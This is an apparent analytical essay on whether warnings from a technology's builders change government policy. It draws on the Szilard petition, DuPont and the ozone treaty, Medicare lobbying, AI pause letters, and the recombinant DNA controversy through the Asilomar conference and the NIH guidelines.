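# When do warnings from the builders of a technology change policy?

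## What counts as a builders' warning, and what counts as a policy change?

People who develop a technology sometimes warn the public about it or ask governments to limit it. Nuclear physicists did this in the 1940s, the biologists who first spliced genes between species did it in the 1970s, chemical companies did it in the 1980s, and AI researchers and companies have done it often in the past decade. Governments have responded in very different ways. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 Manhattan Project colleagues asked that the country not use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had first published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. By 1986, the refrigerant and aerosol gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were suspected of thinning the ozone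 layer. That September DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them, and within a year 24 nations had signed a treaty in Montreal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

Two cases are too few to show that governments listen to companies and ignore scientists. The DuPont case is also less clear than it looks, because a treaty can follow a statement without resulting from it, and a company that asks for limits may mainly want credit for asking. So for each case we need to ask whether the warning changed policy, and whether the people who gave it wanted binding rules or were mostly protecting their reputation.

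### Who is warning

Builders are the scientists, engineers or firms that develop the technology they are warning about. A statement of concern is a public letter, petition, report, pledge or essay in which builders warn of a danger or ask for limits. Szilard's petition was public only in a loose sense, since it went up a chain of command in wartime secrecy. Outside critics don't count as builders, however expert they are. The two American scientists who proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone did not make CFCs, so their warning was not a builders' warning. Statements signed by both builders and outsiders are common, and they count to the extent that builders signed.

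Builders differ a good deal in what they stand to lose. An independent scientist mostly risks losing the respect of colleagues and the freedom to do certain experiments. Paul Berg helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). In Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, he observes that most gene-splicing researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could meet and voice their opinions, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies.

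An employee who warns about an employer's product risks a salary and sometimes a security clearance. Szilard's co-signers were employees in this sense, many of them junior chemists and research assistants. A company head speaks for a firm with products to sell. The director of DuPont's Freon Products Division, for example, signed the company's 1986 statement. A trade association speaks for many firms, so its statements are poor evidence of what any one member wants. Christy Ford Chapin (2019), commenting on Peter Swenson's research into the fight over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, notes that associations that opposed reform often did so without strong support from their members.

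### Five outcomes, and a direction

"Policy changed" can mean anything from a speech to a prison sentence. A five-step scale keeps the meanings apart:

1. **No effect.** Officials carry on as before.
2. **Agenda change.** Officials and the press pay more attention to the problem, with no new rule yet.
3. **Voluntary commitment.** Builders promise to restrain themselves, and nobody can penalise them for breaking the promise. This covers most self-regulation (rules that a profession or industry sets and enforces for itself) and most moratoriums (agreed temporary halts to a kind of work).
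4. **Binding rule.** A law, regulation, funding condition or treaty carries a penalty for breach.
5. **Binding rule that is enforced and lasts.** Someone checks compliance, breaches have consequences, and the rule survives changes of government and of fashion.

A funding condition counts as binding because a laboratory that ignores it can lose its grant. A treaty signature alone does not quite count as binding. When the Los Angeles Times reported on the Montreal pact, the Senate had not yet ratified it, and the American rules that would enforce it had only been proposed.

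Agenda change and binding rules are separate steps because the first often doesn't lead to the second. *When Does Government Listen to the Public?* tracks political attention across all issues that the American federal government addressed from 1971 to 2001. On issues with more voluntary associations, the president's State of the Union address reflected the public's priorities more closely. The study found no such positive effect at later stages of policymaking, where institutions resist change more. The study covers associations in general, not builders, but it is a good reason to doubt that a presidential speech proves a warning worked.

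The scale measures how firm a response was but not its direction, and a warning can speed a technology up. Szilard's petition says that its signers had until recently feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the only defence might have been a counterattack in kind. Such a fear is a reason to build faster.

A statement can also support a small law in order to prevent a larger one. David Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, gives an example from before Medicare. By 1960 Medicare's opponents could see that some version of it would eventually pass, so the American Medical Association and business groups backed a modest, state-based programme for the poor in the hope of preventing a larger one. Congress enacted the small programme that year, but Medicare still passed in 1965. The 1960 law counts as a binding rule on the five-step scale, but its business backers supported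 it to get less government insurance overall. Preemption, where a national law overrides state or local laws on the same matter, can also add one binding rule while reducing the total number of rules.

Policy can also go further than the people who gave the warning wanted. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) lists "threats of regulation" among the things that had gone awry after Berg voiced concern about gene splicing. A record of any case therefore needs to include the step reached, the direction of the change, and whether the people who gave the warning had asked for that direction.

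### Did the warning cause the change?

Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Saying that an actor had influence is therefore a causal claim, and it needs the same kind of evidence as any other. Five checks are useful for testing it.

A warning can only have caused a policy change that came after it, and writers on AI policy do get this order wrong. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the AI debate in Sweden, describes the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It then presents the European Commission's AI legislation as a swift response to such debates. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, as *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital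 Minds* (2024) points out, so the letter can't have caused the proposal. The letter might have affected the text afterwards, since the Act became a focus for worries about AI once public awareness took off. Any such effect would show up in changes made to the draft after March 2023.

The fact that a policy followed a warning is weak evidence on its own that the warning caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a sequence in which the pause letter was followed two months later by a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, then by an American executive order in October 2023 and a British summit the next month. The paper concedes that concern may change the discourse without changing policy, but it treats the progression from alarm to new institutions as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. The dates fit that reading, but public awareness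 of AI was rising over the same period and could have produced both the warnings and the government action.

How closely a policy matches a request depends partly on how specific the request was. Almost any law would match a letter that asks for "regulation", but very few would match one that names a threshold, a penalty and an agency. DuPont asked for a limit on worldwide emissions. The American rules that mirrored the treaty would have halved CFC production by 1998, which matches the request in kind but not obviously in degree.

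Even a close match between what a group wanted and what a law does is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson (2002) note that the match may be an accident, or the group may have asked only for what it already expected to get. The group may also have come to like the law after it passed, in which case the policy shaped the preference. They add that the real contest is often over which options are considered, so a group that gets its choice between two bills it dislikes has not shown much power.

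It is also hard to tell whether a large firm's warning changed policy, because the firm may have influence without it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The paper interprets this as structural power: decision-makers favour economically important interests automatically. The answers are the leaders' own perceptions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a big company's economic importance might move policy while its public statement does nothing. Seventy scientists with a petition lack that importance, so if policy moves their way, the petition or other persuasion is a more plausible cause.

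**Officials' own accounts.** The people who made a decision should know why they made it, but they have reasons to misrepresent it and can misremember it. Dür cites earlier research in which lobby groups boast of their influence and decision-makers deny being influenced. Groups also misjudge each other's influence. In European trade policy, campaigners complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaigners. Accounts are most useful when a document from the time supports them. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that had blocked Medicare, said in 1987 that the 1964 election had made the major difference. Broockman found a White House memo from December 1964 with a count of the new Senate votes, which supports Mills's account.

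Documents can also show where an attempt at influence failed. Szilard's petition is unusually well documented. The Nuclear Museum names the general who held it up and describes how an assistant then filed it as secret. The record usually has gaps, since lobbying behind closed doors leaves few traces, and Dür warns against treating a gap as proof that nothing happened.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests shaped the ozone treaty, along with the political impact of the ozone hole's discovery and the threat of regulation at home. Anyone who credits the company's statement has to say how much it contributed beyond those causes. Public opinion is a rival cause in most cases, since a group whose view is popular will look powerful.

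The hardest check is **what would probably have happened without the warning**, because nobody can observe it. The best available approach is to ask where policy was already heading. Medicare was almost certain to pass after the 1964 election, so business statements in 1965 could hardly have decided whether it passed, though they could still have affected its contents. The same reasoning can reveal hidden influence. A group that ends up with a law it dislikes may have prevented one it would have disliked more, but simply comparing what the group wanted with what it got would count that as a failure.

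Dür recommends combining methods because tracing the steps from a warning to a decision tends to underestimate influence, since some evidence is missing, while comparing what people wanted with what was decided tends to overestimate it, since other causes can produce a match. Dür doesn't say what to do when the two methods disagree. It seems reasonable to rule out influence if the decision came before the warning, however closely they match, and to leave the question open if they match well but no evidence links them.

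### The warnings nobody remembers

Even if every famous warning passed all these checks, it wouldn't follow that warnings usually work. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows why with an example from economics. Scholars had noticed that the governments of five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico) all kept tight control over workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on both repression and growth. Among East Asian countries alone, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider set the figure was 7%, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly slower. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed labour, but the earlier studies had left them out.

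Anyone who studies only famous warnings is in the same position. Famous warnings may share eminent signatories, a vivid danger and heavy press coverage, but so may hundreds of letters that officials threw away. The forgotten letters are also hard to find. *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, which examines nine open letters on climate change that academics published in 2018 and 2019, calls open letters an understudied form of science communication. The category is also loosely defined. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* treats the 1975 conference as a model for scientists' calls for a moratorium, and counts at least two "Asilomars" and several other contenders.

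The bias could also make warnings look less effective than they are, because some may have worked so quickly and quietly that no controversy followed and no historian took an interest. We don't know what share of the forgotten warnings succeeded and what share failed.

A better sample is possible in principle. Dür describes an American project that asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues that nobody had picked for being famous. None of the studies above sampled builders' warnings this way. People chose to write about recombinant DNA, nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals and AI because something notable happened, so if warnings changed policy in two of the four, 50% would not be a meaningful success rate. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, adds that researchers should worry about this bias even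 when they don't want to generalise, and that much of the argument over it is about which cases belong in the comparison. The four cases can still show how a warning affected a decision or failed to. A single case can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that governments never act on scientists' warnings.

### Influence and sincerity

None of this establishes what the builders wanted. A statement is reputational cover when its main use is to protect its authors' standing or put off stricter rules. Such a statement can still change policy a great deal, and sincerity doesn't guarantee any effect.

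The Medicare dispute shows how hard it is to infer motives from public positions. Shortly before the law passed, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support one major part of it. Broockman argues from archives that the business groups opposed the programme throughout and voiced support for limited alternatives once they expected to lose. Swenson argues in *Misrepresented Interests* that business was deeply divided and that scholars have wrongly dismissed real support for moderate reform as camouflage. Both have extensive evidence, and they have disagreed for years. As a test, Broockman suggests comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences.

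A scientist can also sincerely fear an experiment without wanting a law to govern it, preferring that scientists police it themselves. The question for each case is therefore whether the people who gave the warning wanted rules that would bind them, rather than whether they meant what they said.

Whether a warning influenced policy and whether it was sincere are separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other. Builders who wanted binding rules may or may not have changed policy, and the same is true of builders who mainly wanted protection from blame. Officials may ignore a sincere warning, and a company may sincerely want a rule that it profits from.

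## How can a warning reach policy, and why would builders give one?

A letter or petition has no legal force. Before it can lead to a rule, officials have to notice the problem, have a proposal they could enact, and have their own reason to enact it now. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book about the American federal government, that these conditions develop separately and seldom coincide.

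*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) summarizes Kingdon's model of policymaking, which has three streams. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the ideas and proposals that people inside and outside government are working on. The political stream contains whatever affects officials' willingness to act, such as the national mood. A policy window is a short period when the three streams come together, so that officials are paying attention to a problem, have a workable proposal, and have a motive to choose it. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

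### From a statement to a rule

Opportunities to change policy are missed largely because officials' attention shifts before a proposal is ready. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that officials move quickly from issue to issue, while a major proposal takes years or decades to become workable and acceptable to enough people. Anyone who starts drafting when the crisis arrives is too late. The people who succeed usually already have a proposal and wait for a problem that fits it. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, though Cairney notes that in smaller countries and local governments they can sometimes do more to create the opportunity themselves.

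It matters a lot whether a statement of concern includes a proposal, because officials have only a short time in which they can act. They can put draft text more or less straight into a bill, but they can't enact a letter that only asks for "action". Supplying the draft also lets the builders set the terms, because officials in a hurry tend to edit the text they have.

Builders can also help open a window by drawing attention to the problem, but more evidence won't necessarily do that. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, which means that people can understand the same problem in more than one way. Scientists often try to reduce uncertainty by measuring a danger more exactly, but officials may first need to settle what kind of problem it is, which they do partly by emotion and habit. In tobacco policy, campaigners combined the medical findings with appeals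 about harm to children and estimates of the economic cost, and they called smoking an epidemic. Builders may have an advantage over ordinary campaigners because people don't expect anyone to warn against their own product. That probably brings more press coverage, though it also makes people wonder about the motive.

Officials depend on builders for technical knowledge too. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency came to limit sulphur in petrol near the end of the Clinton administration. A new report showed that cleaner petrol would cut harmful emissions much more than other changes, such as redesigning car engines. Carmakers and environmentalists both supported the limit, and the oil refineries that opposed it had trouble arguing with the science. The next administration kept the rule and extended it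 to diesel. (The carmakers, of course, were supporting a limit on somebody else's product.)

A company can also inform regulators through its actions. The economist Thomas Lyon argues in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that when one firm voluntarily meets an environmental goal, regulators learn that the goal is cheaper to reach than they had thought. Politicians may find this more convincing than any lobbying, since the firm has spent its own money.

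A divided industry also helped the petrol rule. On most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, opponents of change formed a single side. Supporters of change were less united, and on 22 of 98 issues they worked against each other. A builder who publicly supports limits divides the opponents and makes it harder for the rest of the industry to say that nobody could comply. In 2003 Lyon found the oil, car, aluminium and electricity industries all split in this way over climate rules.

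Kingdon's account is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for proving what happened. DeLeo and colleagues report critics' complaint that researchers who apply it often fail to define or measure its terms consistently. It is easy to find a policy window once a law has passed. A fairer test is whether the proposal existed before the crisis, and whether similar crises passed without producing a law.

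### How often does policy change at all?

Baumgartner and colleagues compiled the random sample of 98 issues that Dür described, and it gives some idea of the odds. They picked the lobbyists' organisations from official disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, then followed each issue for about four years.

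After two years, policy hadn't changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it hadn't changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. So when policy did change, the change was usually large. These 40 changes can't all be counted as successes for lobbyists, because policy can change for other reasons.

Money predicted very little. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%, both close to chance. In their summary of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed efforts. This is partly because rich groups tended to have poor allies and rich opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. The richer side was defending existing policy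 in seven of these and won six. It wanted change in the other twelve, and policy changed in five.

Money may still matter in politics. Existing policies may already reflect earlier lobbying, and some issues never come up because nobody can afford to raise them. As a Cato Institute review of the book notes, money guarantees a chance to compete over policy, even though it doesn't bring victory.

The executive branch made a much larger difference. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that a side defending existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, which probably explains some of the gap. Even so, a warning seems more likely to change policy if it persuades the White House than if it persuades a rich trade association.

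Most open letters seek attention, but the book says that the amount of media and government attention was not strongly associated with policy change. The counts do show a difference. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high attention (56%), and on 21 of the other 64 (33%). The book's statistical tests, which treat attention as a finer scale, found no significant relationship. The book also points out that causation could run backwards, since journalists and officials may follow an issue because change is likely. It seems that attention might help a bit, and that plenty of rules change with very little of it.

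These figures apply only roughly to builders' warnings, because the sample consists of issues that professional lobbyists were working on, mostly in Congress. It probably undercounts decisions that an agency makes alone, and scientists with specialised knowledge might do better in an agency than in Congress. But existing policy has a general advantage, so we should expect most requests for new limits to fail, whoever makes them. The same advantage gives a builder who wants no new law a strong starting position.

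### Five motives

Builders may have very different reasons for giving a warning, whichever route it takes into policy. They may be afraid of what they are making. They may want a rule that binds their rivals as well as themselves, or one that costs their rivals more. They may hope to forestall a stricter law, or simply want to look responsible. Any one warning could have several of these motives behind it, particularly if many people signed it.

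Fear is the simplest explanation for a builder's warning, and sometimes the right one. But a builder with any of the other motives would probably express fear too, so we can learn little about the motive from the warning's wording. Critics often look instead at conduct and ask why a company that believes its product is dangerous keeps making it. This objection isn't decisive, as a simple example shows.

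Suppose two firms are developing the same risky technology, and each can either slow down or race. The payoffs in this example are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each firm gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table shows one firm's payoffs, and the other firm faces the same ones.

| What the rival does | Slow down | Race | Race, with a penalty of 2 |
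|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both firms race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing together. If a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races, slowing becomes the better choice. A firm that slows gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both firms then slow down, and neither is penalized. Each firm therefore has a good reason to ask for a law that would penalize its own racing, and to keep racing until the law exists.

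This works only if regulators enforce the law fairly reliably. A firm gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. If the penalty is 2, regulators have to catch a racing firm more than half the time.

AI companies and their employees describe their own position similarly. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signers of a July 2026 petition for a government-backed slowdown said that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing alone. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

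The companies could try to agree privately to pause instead of asking for a law, but in the United States this could be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they had a good reason. The features that would make a pause work, such as monitoring and consequences for cheating, would also help prove an unlawful agreement. A law requiring every company to stop at the same point would remove most of this problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

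The example shows that a firm can sincerely ask for a law and still not slow down alone, but it doesn't show that any actual firm is sincere. A company that never intended to slow down could make the same conditional offer and rely on the condition never being met. The offer would then be cheap talk (a statement that carries no penalty for its author, sincere or not). The payoffs aren't evidence of fear either, since two companies in an expensive advertising war might have exactly the same ones and welcome an advertising ban to protect their profits.

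The example also assumes that the firms are evenly matched and that the law applies to both. A firm confident of winning the race might get 4 even when both race, and it would then have no reason to want the law. If a third firm operated in a country without the law, slowing down could give that firm the lead.

### When the rule hurts rivals more

In the race, both firms gain because the rule stops both of them. A firm can also gain from a rule that harms its rivals more than itself. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this in the late 1970s, while reviewing proposed regulations for the American government. He had expected businesses to welcome help in removing expensive rules, but some were afraid that the rules would be removed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons,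 and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition. The Baptists supply the public justification, both groups get what they want, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

Lyon recounts a case from American air-pollution law. Western environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal together won a requirement that every new coal-fired power unit, even one burning low-sulphur coal, have scrubbers to remove sulphur from its smoke. This took away much of the advantage of the western mines that produced cleaner coal. The environmentalists may well have been sincere.

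In Yandle's account, the Baptists who support a regulation for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profit from it are separate groups. A company that warns about its own technology can have both motives, and even its executives may not know which is stronger.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a firm profits from raising its competitors' costs. They consider a dominant firm and several small ones. If the small firms' costs go up, they produce less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a product standard adds $10 to the small firms' cost of making one more unit and $2 to the dominant firm's average cost, and the price rises by $5. The dominant firm then earns $3 more on every unit without selling more units. If customers can easily do without the product, the price rises less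 and the strategy may fail.

Raising competitors' costs can be a better way to hurt them than selling at a loss until they go bankrupt. A dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it benefits even if its rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that early theories of this kind dealt mainly with costs that vary with output. Safety rules often impose fixed costs as well, because a company may need the same compliance staff and the same reports however much it sells. If complying with a rule costs every firm $50 million a year, for example, that is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% for one with revenue of $200 million. The large firm would barely notice the expense, while the small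 one might have to close, and others might never start.

This arithmetic is behind the accusation that large AI companies want regulatory capture (rules that serve the regulated firms instead of the public). It is a reason for suspicion, but not proof. The large firm still pays $50 million, so it gains only if having fewer competitors is worth more than that. If the rule exempts firms below a revenue threshold, the small firm pays nothing and the large one is at a disadvantage. How suspicious a company's request is therefore depends on the details of the rule, especially who is exempt.

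A firm may also want the rule to reward what it has already done. Lyon describes a 2003 conference where an executive of the aluminium company Alcoa explained its decision to testify for mandatory climate legislation. The executive stressed that any law giving out emission permits should account for past progress. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level.

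### Forestalling a stricter law

Builders can also warn about a danger and promise to deal with it themselves in order to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic theory of how this works. Citizens who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, which takes time and money. If an industry voluntarily solves enough of the problem, the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies a campaign, so citizens don't start one.

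Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth 15 to the public and that winning it would cost 10. The public would campaign for it and gain 5 overall. But if the industry first makes voluntary improvements worth 6, a law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The industry avoids more than half of the improvements that the law would have required, and the public gains 6 instead of the 5 it would have gained by campaigning.

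This is why Lyon argues that the public is unlikely to lose from this kind of self-regulation. If the industry does too little, citizens can still campaign, with the resources they have saved. Maxwell and colleagues also found some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. In their study, a greater threat, measured by membership of conservation groups, led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals.

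The good result depends on the improvements being real. If an industry announces improvements worth 6 but doesn't make them, and the public believes the announcement, nobody campaigns and the public gains nothing. So the theory gives us a reason to welcome voluntary action only if outsiders can verify it.

Governments can make forestalling easier by offering a milder alternative. President Clinton proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June after fierce opposition, and later that year presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues that an industry that expects such a replacement has more reason to fight the original bill and less reason to regulate itself in the meantime.

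Lyon also suggests that the likely motive depends on who acts. An industry that makes a commitment together is probably trying to protect itself from regulation that would hurt all its members, while a firm that goes further than its competitors is more likely to be looking for an advantage over them. This is a useful first guess about any statement of concern, but fear could also lead one firm to act alone or a whole profession to act together.

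### Reputation

A company may want to look responsible even when no new law is likely. Innes and Sam (2008) list several rewards that firms may expect from cutting pollution voluntarily, besides deterring new regulation and raising rivals' costs. These firms might avoid legal liability or a boycott, and the authorities might inspect them less often.

A company that makes a statement only to improve its reputation doesn't need it to lead to any rule. Vague wording may even help, because it makes it hard to show that the company has broken its word. But officials can still quote the statement when the company later opposes a bill, and employees may take it more seriously than the executives who approved it.

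### Motives and merits

We can't decide whether to act on a warning just by knowing why builders gave it, because whether a chemical is dangerous doesn't depend on who profits from restricting it. Lyon says DuPont stood to gain more than any other firm from a faster phase-out of CFCs, but judges that the environmental benefits probably outweighed any harm to competition. A regulator who rejected the evidence because DuPont would profit from a phase-out would have made a bad mistake. Self-interest is a reason to check a company's claims against independent evidence, and to look for ways of reducing the danger that don't favour that company.

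Sincerity isn't a good guide to rules either, because people who are honestly worried about a danger can still ask for a rule that costs too much or doesn't work. Yandle's example is the catalytic converter, which American regulators required in cars to reduce emissions. Converters only worked with unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded, so some drivers used leaded petrol and ruined their converters. By Yandle's account, those cars polluted more than they would have if the regulators had required slight changes to the engines instead.

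## Did the recombinant DNA scientists bring about regulation or prevent it?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides.

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA techniques in the early 1970s warned about the dangers before the techniques had harmed anyone. Within two years of their main warning, most American laboratories doing recombinant DNA research had to follow safety rules. Several of the same biologists then lobbied Congress not to turn the rules into a law. The case can therefore be used as an example of responsible science or of avoiding regulation, depending on which of these events one emphasizes.

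### The letters of 1973 and 1974

The trouble started with an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned in 1971. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, during most of the dispute.)

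One postponed experiment made little difference once other laboratories could easily do similar ones. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a research meeting in New Hampshire about a much simpler way to join DNA that he had developed with Stanley Cohen. Two scientists there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the participants talked for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

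In a letter reproduced in *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), Singer and Söll wrote that nobody had yet established a hazard but that prudence called for taking the possibility seriously. They asked the Academy for a study committee, which could recommend guidelines if they seemed appropriate, but they didn't ask anyone to stop work.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for one day in April 1974. Their report, by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, went much further than the 1973 letter. It had eleven signers, among them Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the easy method, and James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

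- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the bacteria didn't already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria

The scientists asked only for careful thought about a third type of experiment, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Baltimore later explained that the arguments about this type were vaguer, and that taking a strong position on it would have made the whole letter harder to accept. Grace (2015) quotes his explanation in *The Asilomar Conference*, taking it from *Genetic Alchemy*, Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history of the controversy.

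The Berg letter also made unusually exact requests of the government. It asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The signers gave up some of their own research for the moratorium. Baltimore, for one, set aside planned polio studies that used the technique, Distillations reports. Many scientists protested against the moratorium, which the signers could not enforce, but they observed it anyway. Baltimore knows of no violation outside the Soviet Union.

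### What Asilomar decided

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, came from the United States and 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting was over. Baltimore opened by telling the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

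For three days the scientists didn't agree. A working group on bacteria presented a long and strict set of rules. A group on viruses wrote only two pages, concluding that existing guidelines for cancer viruses were enough for most experiments. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, wrote a dissent calling for safer methods first. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier, now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions.

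On the third evening several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists could be liable for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their experiments. Berg told Grace that some of the scientists "blanched". The organising committee spent the night writing a statement, and at noon the next day the participants approved it by a show of hands. Four or five voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

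The final text, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, ended the moratorium for most experiments on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment.

| Containment | When to use it | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
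| Low | The organism is new, but probably not much more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; weakened bacteria |
| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

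The statement then assigned experiments to levels. Frog DNA, for example, could go into the safest available bacteria in a low-risk laboratory. DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate containment and bacteria that could hardly grow outside the laboratory, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people. The statement asked scientists to avoid a few experiments entirely, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

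Much of this was guesswork, and Berg and colleagues admitted it. They called the estimates "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them in both directions. The weakened bacteria, an idea that Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, made agreement easier because nobody had to prove an experiment safe if its products couldn't survive an escape. (Grace notes that the weakened strains later proved hardier than their makers had believed.)

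The organisers kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore says they left human gene alteration and biological warfare for the future, and Berg has said they deliberately kept ethics out. One working group did recommend an international treaty against military uses. On the third morning the participants received, but never formally discussed, an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely on their own and asked them to extend the moratorium until the public had a say.

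### From the meeting to a condition of funding

The day after Asilomar ended, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The permanent rules took 16 months. The committee produced a draft in July 1975, but 48 biologists petitioned the NIH, complaining that the draft substantially lowered the safety standards. The committee finished another draft in December.

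Fredrickson, who had become director that year, then decided to hold a public hearing before issuing the guidelines. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes the committee's chairman returning from the telephone with drooping shoulders to give the others news of the decision. The hearing led to some changes, mostly administrative, and the guidelines came out on 23 June 1976.

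The evidence that the scientists influenced policy is about as strong as such evidence gets. The NIH acted after the Berg letter and did what the letter had asked. The steps in between are also documented. For example, Fredrickson's predecessor issued a statement promising prompt action on the day of the letter's press conference. It helped that the NIH was already involved and trusted the biologists. It paid for most of the Asilomar meeting and employed Singer, one of the organisers.

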